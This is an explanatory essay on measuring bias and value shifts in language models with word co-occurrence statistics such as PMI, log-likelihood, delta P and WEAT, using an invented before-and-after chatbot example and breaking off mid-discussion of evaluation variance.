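# Can Word Co-occurrence Measures Detect Value Shifts in Language Models?

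## What is counted and what is inferred from it

A co-occurrence measure counts how often two words appear near each other in a body of text. Linguists have long used such counts to study what words mean and how people use them. Researchers who evaluate language models have a model write a large amount of text, count which words appear near "she", "Muslim" or "immigrant", and report the result as a measure of the model's bias. The counting is inexpensive and anyone can repeat it. A difference in counts between an older and a newer version of the same model may suggest that the model's values have changed, but this is harder to establish than the counts themselves because values can't be counted directly in a text.

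### Models, prompts and answers

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce text, a computer draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and the text the computer appends is the answer. Because the draws are random, one prompt can lead to many different answers, so anyone who studies a model's output is studying a sample of what it might have written.

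Developers train a model in stages. During pre-training, the model adjusts its probabilities to fit an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Some developers add a shorter mid-training stage on more carefully chosen material. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by preference optimisation, in which it learns to produce the kind of answer that raters preferred out of a pair. Developers save versions of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and researchers can test each one separately. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints for social bias. The early checkpoints often could not give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question, even with five worked examples in the prompt.

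### Words, windows and lemmas

To count co-occurrences, researchers must decide what "near" means. Gries and Durrant describe the three usual conventions in *Analyzing co-occurrence data*. Surface co-occurrence counts any two words within a fixed distance of each other, often four or five words. Textual co-occurrence counts words that share a clause, sentence or paragraph. Syntactic co-occurrence requires a grammatical tie, such as that between a verb and its object. Surface co-occurrence is the most common choice, and the stretch of text it covers is called the window.

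A window is easy to apply, but it can count two words as a pair when the sentence does not connect them. In "Immigrants pay taxes, and the burden on hospitals has fallen", the word "burden" is the fifth word after "immigrants", so a window of five words either side records a pair, although nothing in the sentence connects immigrants to a burden. *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (2026) objects that surface counts in general pick up accidental pairs and that the choice of width is arbitrary. The case for a short window is empirical. Stubbs (2004) reports that the evidence for a word's meaning often lies within a few words of it. Wider windows tend to capture the topic of the passage instead.

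Researchers must also decide what counts as the same word. They can group a word's inflected forms under its dictionary form, or lemma, so that "immigrant" also covers "immigrants". Gries and Durrant give the example of "arguing strongly" and "argued strongly", which count as one combination if grouped by lemma and as two otherwise.

Co-occurrence measures rest on an idea that Gries and Durrant quote from the linguist Zellig Harris: "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". Words that appear near different words tend to mean different things. This claim about words does not by itself justify conclusions about the writer's opinions, so using co-occurrence to measure values needs further justification.

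In an invented example, a developer retrains a chatbot and wants to know whether its outlook has changed. Both versions answer the same 1,000 prompts, and the lemma "immigrant" occurs 400 times in each set of answers. "Burden" appears within five words of it 20 times before retraining and 32 times after, a rise from 5% of the mentions to 8%. It would be hasty to conclude from this that the new version thinks worse of immigrants.

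*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, uses the term "stereotype leakage" for skewed co-occurrence between words for groups, such as "immigrant", and words for traits. It looks for such pairs within a window of five tokens.

### Three different quantities

"The model associates immigrants with burdens" could refer to word pairs in the model's training text, word pairs in the text it writes, or the probability it gives to "burden" as the next word after a particular opening. People treat these meanings as interchangeable, but the claim can be true in one sense and false in another.

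Counts in training text describe the data. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training, reports which words share a sentence with words for gender, religion and race. Its stated aim was to document the data, not any one model. "Military" and "criminal" were associated more with men, and "married" and "happy" more with women. The average sentiment of the words around male and female pronouns hardly differed, so two summaries of the same co-occurrences can give different impressions.

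Counts in generated text describe a sample of a model's output. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that these counts require only the generated answers, so outsiders can apply them to a commercial model even if the company keeps the model's inner workings private.

Measuring next-word probabilities requires no sampling. The researcher supplies an opening and records the probabilities the model assigns to the next word, if the developer allows access to them. If retraining doubles a word's probability at some point in a sentence from one in ten thousand to two in ten thousand, the change is clear in the probabilities but would usually be undetectable in a few hundred sampled mentions. However, the probability applies only to that opening, while a thousand free answers cover many contexts that nobody thought to write down.

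Yahia and colleagues tested whether a model's preference for a stereotype is stronger when the stereotyped words co-occur more strongly in its pre-training text. They measured this preference by comparing the model's probability for sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" with its probability for the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". At the start of training there was no correlation. From step 2,000 onwards it was positive and statistically significant for both of the models they tracked through early training, and it largely persisted in the model they followed through post-training.

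The quantities are related but not interchangeable, especially for comparing versions of a model. Retraining cannot alter the word pairs in the pre-training text, so if the chatbot in the invented case has changed, the change has to appear in its output or its probabilities.

### Early uses in language models

The early studies that introduced the method to the field used models far weaker than any current chatbot. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, trained small networks on three collections of text, had each network generate a million tokens, and scored every word by whether it appeared more often near female words or male ones, using a window of ten words on each side. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two rates, so zero means no lean. The word lists contain some odd choices, such as placing "wife" on the male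 list and "husband" on the female one.

Bordia and Bowman scored both the training text and the output, so they could compare the two. The average size of a word's lean was 0.72 in the news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and 0.51 in the text that the network wrote after training on them. Individual words kept even less of their lean. Across the three collections, one extra point of lean in the training text went with only 0.22 to 0.40 extra points in the output. Someone who inspected only the training data would therefore have made a poor guess at what the network wrote about any given word.

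The method became widely known through *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3. The researchers gave the model openings such as "He was very" and "She would be described as", sampled 800 continuations of each, and counted the adjectives and adverbs. "Beautiful" appeared 158 times with the female pronoun, while the average for all words counted with that pronoun was about 24. In a separate test, they compared probabilities and found that for 83% of 388 occupations, the model was more likely to continue an opening such as "The detective was a" with a male word than a female one. They also counted words around the names of religions and found "violent" and "terrorism" more often near Islam than near other religions.

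Other papers repeated the procedure. *GLaM* (2021), on a later Google model, again sampled 800 outputs per prompt and found that "pretty" was the most common description after "She". *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that almost 80 of the 100 most frequent adjectives were the same for men and women. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large suite of standard tests, uses co-occurrence with stereotyped terms as one of its regular bias metrics, and *FairLangProc* (2025) provides ready-made software for that metric.

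The researchers who introduced these counts acknowledged their limits. The GPT-3 researchers warned that their prompts had pushed the model to talk about race, and that a passage about slavery will contain negative words whatever its author thinks of the people it describes. The Megatron-Turing team noted that adjective counts leave out the sentiment and context of each adjective. Bordia and Bowman thought their corrected models very likely still had biases that their measure could not detect.

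Recent studies use far more text and are often just as cautious about what they infer from it. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) collected 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models and counted words from fixed lists across each whole story. Stories for sons contained 8.5% more words of agency, such as striving and achieving, than stories for daughters, and 6.7% fewer words of communion, meaning warmth and connection. They call this a shift in narrative language and write that it would take additional evidence to show that the stories restrict what girls or boys can imagine for themselves. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) counts which attributes of a character occur together, such as occupation and gender, instead of counting words. It relies on 247 human raters to judge which of the resulting associations are harmful.

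### Values, stances and dispositions

A stance is the position a text takes on a question: for, against or neutral. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" calls for a stance, while "What is the current immigration rate?" calls only for a fact. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) treats values as hidden positions that underlie a model's answers to questions that call for a stance. It estimates a model's value on a topic by averaging, over many prompts, the probability that the model's answer takes each stance. The drift between two checkpoints is the later average minus the earlier one.

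Their results show how much this can depend on the training data. They fine-tuned the same small Llama model on two public datasets. With WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, the neutral share of the model's answers on immigration rose by 0.38. With Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions, the neutral share barely changed and the supportive share rose by 0.15.

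A value shift in the full sense is a change in a model's evaluative dispositions, its stable tendencies to judge or act in certain ways across situations. A drift in expressed stance is not enough to establish one, because a model may take a position in one setting and not in another. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models took the Political Compass questionnaire in several languages, between 40 and 50 percent of their pairwise rankings in English were reversed in Spanish or French. Some of those models scored so close together that their order meant little to begin with, and a few influential questions differ in substance between the English and the official Spanish version. Even so, a score from the English test is weak evidence of a disposition.

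By contrast, *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) describes a change that generalized to some extent. The researchers trained models to give lower ratings to one value at a time from the ten in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme. Ratings fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points on descriptions of that value that the models had not seen in training, while ratings of the other values fluctuated by 0.6 points or less, so the models had learned more than a list of answers. These are still questionnaire ratings, which measure conduct only indirectly.

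Many changes in a model's text are not value shifts, and changes in vocabulary are the clearest example. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had a Llama model complete nearly 10,000 medical abstracts before and after post-training. The adjective "nuanced" went from 0.6 occurrences per million words to 51.4, and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2. These increases more likely reflect the taste of the people who rate answers than a new respect for nuance in the model. In a follow-up experiment, participants chose the variant with more of these words 52.4% of the time, a slight preference that training can magnify.

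Topic and style can affect the invented chatbot in the same way. If retraining leads it to discuss public budgets more often, "burden" will appear more often too, along with taxes and spending. If it starts listing the arguments on both sides, "burden" will appear in every list of objections, even though a rebuttal follows. Style can even change a measured stance. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat made their models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides.

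### Reliability and validity

The terms reliability and validity, from psychological testing, help distinguish the possible errors. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. A co-occurrence measure could be repeated with new answers from the same model, reworded prompts, or a different selection from the same word list. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score.

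*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that the correlation between a measure and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. If repeated counts have a reliability of 0.49, their correlation with a model's actual behaviour cannot exceed 0.7, however well the researcher chose the words.

A count can, however, be highly reliable without measuring values. The surge in "nuanced" would very probably recur in any new sample from the same two models, but it would still be useless as a measure of values. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) adopts a strict definition of validity from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. By that standard, the increase from 20 to 32 measures a value shift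 only if the chatbot has something like an attitude to immigrants and a change in that attitude produced the additional pairs.

### The five premises

To get from those counts to the claim that retraining changed the chatbot's values, one needs all of the following.

1. The counts show an association: "burden" occurs near "immigrant" more often than the overall frequency of the two words would lead one to expect.
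2. The association differs between the two versions by more than chance.
3. The chosen words stand for the value: "burden" near "immigrant" is a fair sign of a low regard for immigrants.
4. The difference is one of attitude and not of wording.
5. The attitude is a disposition that affects behaviour.

Each of these can fail independently. Retraining might have made "burden" more common everywhere, including in answers about disease and debt. The number of pairs would then rise even though the association between the two words was no stronger, which is why linguists use formulas that correct for word frequency. The difference might also be due to chance. The old version would not produce exactly 20 pairs if given the same 1,000 prompts again, and without a standard error nobody can tell whether 32 is within its normal variation.

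Even if the difference were larger and steadier, "burden" might still be a poor measure of hostility to immigrants. Answers can mention the burden of paperwork that immigrants face, or the tax burden they help to carry, without expressing a low opinion of them. A sentence can also use the word in the intended sense but reject the idea. "Economists doubt that immigrants are a burden" adds one to the count just as the accusation would, so a version that rebuts the accusation more often will look more hostile. The count would also rise if "burden" merely replaced "strain" in otherwise unchanged sentences. Conversely, a chatbot could turn against immigrants and write "drain" and "threat" without changing the count for "burden".

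A chatbot might start writing harsher paragraphs about immigration when asked for its view, yet still treat immigrants as it did before when it summarises an asylum claim, ranks job applicants or drafts a letter to a landlord.

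## Association scores and word frequency

If a chatbot pairs "immigrant" with "burden" 20 times in 400 mentions of "immigrant", that may be many or few, depending on how often it writes "burden" about everything else. Linguists have several formulas for comparing the number of pairs with the number expected by chance. Two formulas can rank the same word pairs in opposite orders, and one can show a large difference between two versions of a model where another shows none.

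### The two-by-two table

Suppose that the older chatbot's 1,000 answers run to 200,000 words. Each word has a window around it, five words on either side, so there are 200,000 windows, and 400 of them surround "immigrant". The chatbot used "burden" 200 times. Each use falls within the windows of its ten neighbours, so 2,000 windows contain the word, or 1% of the total. Sorting the windows by both words gives four cells:

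| | "burden" in the window | no "burden" | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| window around "immigrant" | a = 20 | b = 380 | 400 |
| window around any other word | c = 1,980 | d = 197,620 | 199,600 |
| total | 2,000 | 198,000 | N = 200,000 |

If "burden" had no connection with "immigrant", it would appear in about 1% of the windows around "immigrant" too, which is 4 windows. The observed count is 20. In general, the expected count is the row total times the column total, divided by N.

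Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

PMI = log₂ [ p(x, y) ÷ ( p(x) × p(y) ) ] = log₂ (observed ÷ expected) = log₂ (20 ÷ 4) = 2.32 bits

Here p(x, y) is the share of windows that surround "immigrant" and contain "burden", while p(x) and p(y) are the shares that meet each condition separately. A score of zero means that the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and each additional bit means twice as often. The score is easier to remember as a comparison of two rates. "Burden" appears in 5% of the windows around "immigrant" and in 1% of all windows, and log₂(5 ÷ 1) is also 2.32.

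The odds ratio compares the two rows of the table. The odds of finding "burden" are 20 to 380 near "immigrant" and 1,980 to 197,620 elsewhere, so the odds ratio is (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = 5.25. This is close to the fivefold ratio behind the PMI score because "burden" is uncommon in both rows.

The log-likelihood ratio measures how much evidence there is that the words are connected. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, recommended it for text. It compares two explanations of the table. Under one, "burden" has the same rate everywhere, 1%. Under the other, it has a rate of 5% near "immigrant" and 0.99% elsewhere. The score is twice the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the observed counts under the two explanations, which works out as a sum over the four cells:

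G² = 2 × Σ observed × ln (observed ÷ expected)

For this table G² is 33.2, so the counts are about 16 million times as probable with two rates as with one. The 16 million should not be taken literally, because the calculation treats the windows as independent and in real text they are not. G² also grows with the amount of text. Doubling every cell of the table would double G² but leave PMI unchanged.

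All three scores are symmetric: they come out the same whichever word one starts from. Delta P is directional. It comes from the psychology of learning, where it expresses how well a cue predicts an outcome:

ΔP (from "immigrant" to "burden") = a ÷ (a + b) − c ÷ (c + d) = 0.050 − 0.010 = 0.040

ΔP (from "burden" to "immigrant") = a ÷ (a + c) − b ÷ (b + d) = 0.010 − 0.002 = 0.008

Some pairs are much more lopsided than this. After "according", the next word is nearly always "to", but "to" follows thousands of different words. PMI gives that pair a single score, while delta P gives it a high score in one direction and a low score in the other.

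### Rare pairs and frequent pairs

Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, offered PMI to dictionary makers, who at the time sorted the senses of a word by hand from printed examples, as a way to find a word's typical companions in millions of words of text. Correcting for frequency is useful for that task. "Set off" occurred about 70 times in a mainly British collection of 7.3 million words, and Church and Hanks counted "set" before "off" 463 times in 44 million words of Associated Press news. Despite the different counts, the scores are similar, at 6.1 and 6.2 bits. They also found that "man" came before "woman" 256 times in the news reports and after it only 56 times, and remarked that such imbalances reflected biases "ranging from sexism to syntax".

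PMI's weakness is that it favours rare words. If two words occur once each in a million words of text, side by side, their joint probability and the probability of each word are all one in a million, so their PMI is log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits. Two words that occur 100 times each, always together, score log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, despite having a hundred times as much evidence. When two words always occur together, PMI depends only on how rare they are. Log-likelihood reverses the order, scoring the rarer pair about 30 and the more frequent pair about 2,040. Delta P is 1 for both.

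Church and Hanks knew that PMI was unstable at small counts, and in most of their paper they left out pairs that occurred five times or fewer, a threshold they called simple but arbitrary. They didn't apply it to a table of things people drink in the news. Martinis rank first in that table, with 12.6 bits from three occurrences, and water ranks next to last, with 7.2 bits from 43 occurrences.

The same thing can easily happen with a chatbot. If "freeloader" appears twice in the 200,000 words, and one of those uses is near "immigrant", the expected count is 0.04 and PMI is 4.6 bits. That is twice the score for "burden", so one sentence has outweighed twenty. If a fresh set of answers happens not to include that sentence, the count is zero and PMI has no finite value, because zero has no logarithm. Researchers deal with this by adding a small constant to every count or by replacing all negative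 scores with zero, a variant called positive PMI. Both methods affect rare words most, and many of the ugliest words a model could use about a group are rare.

Fan (2026), in *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings*, works out how unstable the score is. With PMI in natural logarithms, its approximate variance is

1/n(xy) − 1/n(x) − 1/n(y) + 2n(xy) ÷ ( n(x) × n(y) ) − 1/N

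where n(xy) is the number of windows with both words, and n(x) and n(y) are the numbers with each. When a pair is much rarer than either of its words, the first term outweighs the rest, so the precision of PMI depends almost entirely on the number of pairs. A million words of answers don't help much if only three of them contain the pair. For the 20 pairs of "immigrant" and "burden" the formula gives a standard error of about 0.3 bits, and halving it would take about four times as much text. Fan checked the formula by simulation but left out the rarest words, because their counts were too small for it to hold. Those words also gave biased scores: with 50,000 windows, PMI for low-frequency pairs was still off by 0.05 to 0.17 on average, against less than 0.02 for commoner ones. The derivation assumes independent draws, and Fan acknowledges that natural text violates this.

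A generation earlier, Dunning objected to the tests that researchers were using to decide which word pairs were really associated. Those tests assume that the counts follow a bell curve, which is reasonable for common events but badly wrong for rare ones. Rare words make up most of the vocabulary. In newswire text, words rarer than one in 50,000 account for 20 to 30% of the running text, and they include ordinary words such as "landscape", "praised" and "winter". For a word with an expected count of 0.01, assuming a bell curve exaggerates the significance of seeing it at least once by a factor of about 4 × 10²⁰.

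Dunning compared log-likelihood with Pearson's chi-squared, the usual test, on about 32,000 words of market reports from a Swiss bank. Log-likelihood ranked "the swiss", "can be", "previous year" and "mineral water" highest among adjacent word pairs. Chi-squared ranked pairs that occurred only once highest, including the misspelled "sees posibilities". By the normal rules of thumb, chi-squared was applicable to only 11 of the 2,693 pairs, and all 11 contained "the".

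Log-likelihood became a standard tool after this, but using it to measure the strength of an association remained controversial, as Moore (2004) observed in *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*. Dunning had already conceded that words in a text are never truly independent, so the score was useful for ranking strongly associated pairs but was not really a test of independence.

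The linguist Stefan Evert sorts the formulas by the question that a researcher wants to answer. PMI and the odds ratio measure effect size, or how far the observed count exceeds the expected one. Log-likelihood measures significance, or how much evidence there is for any association at all, even a slight one. In Evert's view, the best measure therefore depends on the researcher's purpose. Stefan Gries is more critical of scores such as log-likelihood, arguing that they mostly reflect how frequent the words are and should not be read as strengths of association. Gries would report frequency and association as two separate numbers.

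Gries's argument is the stronger one for comparing two versions of a model. Retraining often makes a chatbot's answers longer or shorter. If the new version wrote twice as much in exactly the same way, its log-likelihood score for "immigrant" and "burden" would double, even though its treatment of immigrants had not changed. PMI and the odds ratio would not change. Log-likelihood is still useful for deciding which pairs have enough evidence to examine, as long as its scores are not compared across versions as measures of association strength.

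### Shared neighbours

Everything so far concerns first-order association, where two words appear together. In second-order association, two words share neighbours, whether or not they appear together. Apsel and Jones (2025), in *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models*, contrast "boat" and "dock", which often appear in the same passage, with "boat" and "ship", which may seldom do so but appear alongside the same other words.

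Researchers usually measure the association between words with word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that a program computes for each word from its surroundings in a large body of text. Words with similar surroundings get similar lists. If we picture each list as an arrow, the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the words are. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

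The best-known bias test of this kind is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan introduced it in a 2016 draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, which was published in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into pairs of categories as fast as they can. People are quicker when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of which ideas a person associates.

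WEAT replaces speed with cosines. It needs two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w) = mean cosine of w with the pleasant words − mean cosine of w with the unpleasant words

The effect size is the gap between the two sets of target words, in units of standard deviation:

d = ( mean s of the flowers − mean s of the insects ) ÷ standard deviation of s over all flowers and insects

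The effect size cannot exceed 2. In the 2016 draft, which used embeddings from 840 billion tokens of web text, comparing flowers with insects on pleasant and unpleasant words gave 1.50. Comparing White American names with Black American names on the same kind of words gave 1.41, and comparing male with female names on career and family words gave 1.81. According to the draft, these numbers should not be read like those from psychology studies. The "subjects" are words, not people, so a small p-value means that the result would be unlikely if the same words were assigned to the sets at random, and does not describe variation among the people who wrote the text.

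The size of the effects is also open to doubt. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution with WEAT results because Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias.

WEAT reflects both first-order association (direct co-occurrence) and second-order association (shared neighbours), because the GloVe embeddings behind it combine the two. Apsel and Jones measured the two separately by rerunning the ten tests on 67 million words of web text, once with positive PMI in place of the cosine and once with a score for shared neighbours. Counting direct co-occurrences was enough to find nine of the ten biases at statistical significance, while the shared-neighbour score found only five. The exception in direct co-occurrence was the link between mental illness and words for "temporary", which was weak there (0.34) but very strong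 in shared neighbours (1.71). An earlier sensitivity analysis by Brunet and colleagues in 2019 had found that second-order effects contribute substantially to WEAT scores, so the balance probably varies with the method and the text.

Their breakdown also shows that a single score combining four sets of words can hide where a bias comes from. The association of men with careers and women with families came entirely from the women's names, since men's names were equally close to career and family words. In direct co-occurrence, White names and Black names were both either closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones or showed no reliable difference. The bias lay in the wider gap for White names. A reader who saw only the summary score of 0.92 could easily think the text paired Black names mainly with unpleasant words.

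Second-order measures have an advantage in studying values because they can detect synonyms. If the retrained chatbot replaces "burden" with "drain", the count and PMI for "burden" both fall, but a measure of shared neighbours can show that the two words have similar meanings. A researcher who uses PMI has to anticipate the synonyms and list them. The disadvantage of second-order measures is that a cosine can't be traced to particular sentences, whereas anyone can find and read the 20 passages behind a PMI score.

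Embeddings may not preserve the associations in a text precisely. In theory, the program word2vec learns a number for each pair of words that equals their PMI minus a constant. Fan trained it on the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English, and compared the learned numbers with PMI for 21 word pairs. When PMI rose by one unit, the learned number rose by only about 0.70 instead of 1. The Brown Corpus is very small for training embeddings, but it is five times as large as the invented chatbot's output, so embeddings trained on a few thousand answers would have the same problem or a worse one.

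### PMI as a measure of bias

PMI can compare two groups directly. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, define the gender bias of a word C as its PMI with a list A of female words minus its PMI with a list B of male words. Writing each PMI as a conditional probability over a base rate makes the base rate cancel:

PMI(A, C) − PMI(B, C) = log [ p(C | A) ÷ p(C) ] − log [ p(C | B) ÷ p(C) ] = log [ p(C | A) ÷ p(C | B) ]

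The bias therefore simplifies to the kind of score that Bordia and Bowman used, the logarithm of the ratio of a word's rate near female words to its rate near male words. In the English Wikipedia of 2014, "nurse" scored 1.32 in natural logarithms, which means it was 3.7 times as likely to appear near words like "she" and "woman" as near their male counterparts. A difference of cosines is harder to interpret. For words that are uncommon near both lists, the ratio is also close to an odds ratio, which has a standard formula for a confidence interval.

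Valentini and colleagues tested whether the simpler PMI measure tracks real gender proportions as well as embeddings do. They used US data on the share of women in various occupations and among people with androgynous names such as Kelly and Jamie. The PMI measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the occupational figures and 0.78 with the names. Two kinds of embedding trained on the same text both had correlations of 0.71 with the occupations and 0.75 with the names. The 2016 draft of the WEAT paper reported higher correlations, 0.90 and 0.84, but it used far more text, so those figures do not show that embeddings are the better measure.

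These correlations are good evidence that the measure picks up something real in the text, but it is less clear that they are evidence about attitudes. Most nurses in the United States are women, and a text that reports this without comment will place "nurse" near "she". Caliskan-Islam and colleagues called such associations "veridical" to distinguish them from prejudices. A chatbot that encoded accurate information about the labour market, but no view about who should do which job, would get much the same scores as one that encoded the view that nursing is women's work. If retraining moved the scores away from the census figures, the chatbot might have become less prejudiced or just less accurate, and a researcher could not tell which from the counts.

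### Bias in shuffled text

A measure can agree with census data and still be affected by irrelevant factors such as word frequency. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) found that the most frequent English words leaned male in standard embeddings, and that less frequent words leaned female in GloVe. Common words may really occur more often in male contexts, but the pattern could also be an artefact of the method. To find out, they randomly shuffled the words in the text, which removed the real co-occurrence patterns.

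The researchers put all the words of the 2021 English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion, in random order, five separate times. Each word kept its frequency but its neighbours were random, so no word could have a meaningful gender bias. Both kinds of embedding still showed a male bias that grew with a word's frequency and was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. With GloVe, rare words again scored as female. The PMI measure showed no clear dependence on frequency, though it leaned slightly male throughout, in both the shuffled and the real text.

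Valentini and colleagues suspect the cause is the unequal frequency of the gendered words themselves. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in that Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million. This imbalance may be worth studying in its own right, and a plain word count will measure it, but it should not affect a measure of how a text portrays women and men when it mentions them.

The finding matters for comparisons between model versions because retraining often changes word frequencies. For example, a developer might train a chatbot to write "they" where it used to write "he". An embedding-based score could then shift for many occupations, even if the remaining uses of "he" and "she" kept the same kinds of neighbouring words. PMI is much less sensitive to such changes, but its small male lean in shuffled text suggests that it should also be computed on shuffled answers, with that result as the zero point.

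### Laws of meaning change

Something very similar happened in historical linguistics, in research on how word meanings change over time. Researchers fitted embeddings to the books of each decade, measured how far each word moved from one decade to the next, and proposed general laws. The proposed laws were that frequent words change meaning more slowly than rare ones, that words with many senses change faster, and that words that are typical members of their category change more slowly.

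Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested these laws on a century of English fiction, using five-word snippets from Google Books. For a control, they randomly assigned the snippets to decades. Unlike the shuffled Wikipedia, this control kept each word in its original phrase and removed only the dates. Every "decade" then had the same mixture of old and new usage, so word meanings did not change from one to the next.

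The correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change of meaning was −0.748 in the real data and −0.747 in the shuffled data, so nearly all of the supposed law was a by-product of the method. Rare words have noisier representations, and the method counts that noise as change. A regression that also included the number of senses explained 68% of the variation in the real data and 60% in the shuffled data. Dubossarsky and colleagues concluded that the effects may exist but are far weaker than claimed. One of the laws they found to be weaker, on typical members of a category, came from an earlier paper led by Dubossarsky.

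They also compared three ways of representing words, using repeated samples from a single year, 1999, so that any correlation between frequency and apparent change had to be an artefact. With raw co-occurrence counts, the correlation was −0.915. The frequency correction in positive PMI weakened it to −0.295, but compressing the PMI scores into embeddings, a routine step that usually improves performance, strengthened it again to −0.793.

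The slides *Modelling interaction in the lexicon* describe a more targeted check, which artificially changes how often one word occurs in text from a single period and measures whether the word's meaning appears to shift.

A developer can compare an old and a new chatbot using almost the same random split as for the snippets. The developer pools both chatbots' answers, splits them at random into two groups, and computes the "change" between the groups. Retraining can't explain this change, because the split ignores which version gave each answer. If the difference between the real versions is no larger, it needs no explanation beyond chance.

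### One change, several answers

The retrained chatbot put "burden" near "immigrant" 32 times in 400 mentions, compared with 20 times for the old one. If its answers again run to 200,000 words but "burden" now appears in 3,200 windows, or 1.6% of the total, the expected count near "immigrant" rises from 4 to 6.4. The observed count is then five times the expected count for both chatbots.

| | Before | After | Change |
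|---|---|---|---|
| Observed pairs | 20 | 32 | +60% |
| Expected pairs | 4 | 6.4 | +60% |
| PMI (bits) | 2.32 | 2.32 | none |
| Odds ratio | 5.25 | 5.39 | +3% |
| Log-likelihood (G²) | 33.2 | 53.7 | +62% |
| ΔP, "immigrant" to "burden" | 0.040 | 0.064 | +60% |
| ΔP, "burden" to "immigrant" | 0.0081 | 0.0081 | +1% |

A developer who looked only at raw counts, log-likelihood or the first delta P would report that the association had grown by more than half, but one who used PMI would report no change. All of these calculations are correct. The change in PMI between two versions is the logarithm of the word's growth factor near "immigrant" minus the logarithm of its growth factor overall: log₂ (8 ÷ 5) − log₂ (1.6 ÷ 1) = 0.68 − 0.68 = 0. Delta P is the difference between two percentages rather than their ratio, so when both percentages grow by 60%, delta P also grows by 60%.

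The choice between the raw rate and PMI depends on the question. The raw rate is the right figure for measuring what people will read. Someone who asks the new chatbot about immigrants will see "burden" in 8% of the mentions instead of 5%, even if the word has also become more common in answers about debt. PMI is the better guide for testing the claim that the chatbot now thinks worse of immigrants in particular, because it accounts for how common the word is overall.

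But PMI can overcorrect. Suppose that all 1,000 prompts are about immigration. Most of the windows that contain "burden" but do not surround "immigrant" may still be about immigrants, referring to them with words such as "they", "newcomers" or "refugees". If the new version has become more hostile in all of these sentences, the base rate rises too, and PMI subtracts the change it was meant to detect. Taking the base rate from answers on unrelated topics avoids this problem. If "burden" still appears in 1% of those windows after retraining, its rate near "immigrant" has risen from 5 to 8 times the base rate, an increase of 0.68 bits. If its rate on unrelated topics has also risen, to 1.6%, the increase was general.

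A comparison group also helps. Using the ratio from Valentini and colleagues, the developer could divide the rate of "burden" near "immigrant" by its rate near "citizen". If the rate rose from 5% to 8% near "immigrant" and from 2% to 3.2% near "citizen", the ratio is 2.5 both times, and the chatbot draws the same distinction between the two groups as before. It would still help to report all four percentages with the ratio. If "burden" has also become more common near "pensioner", "student" and "patient", the chatbot may have started to describe people in general as burdens. That could well be a change in values, and only the raw rates would show it, since PMI would not change for any group.

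## Telling a change from chance variation

The older chatbot put "burden" near "immigrant" 20 times, but it might do so 15 times, or 26, in a second set of answers. The rise to 32 after retraining is evidence of a change only if it is larger than the differences between sets of answers from the same version of the chatbot.

Until recently, evaluations of language models seldom reported how much their results could vary by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observed that the industry usually printed the highest score in bold, often without testing whether the lead was statistically significant. The paper adapts error analysis from other sciences to tests with scored questions, and most of its methods also apply to word counts.

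### Sources of variation

Besides the random draws behind each answer, the choice of prompts adds variation of its own. Another 1,000 prompts, chosen just as sensibly, might include more questions about hospital budgets and fewer about citizenship tests, and "burden" would be more common for that reason alone. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with a standard identity:

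total variance = variance of the average result from prompt to prompt + average variance among answers to the same prompt

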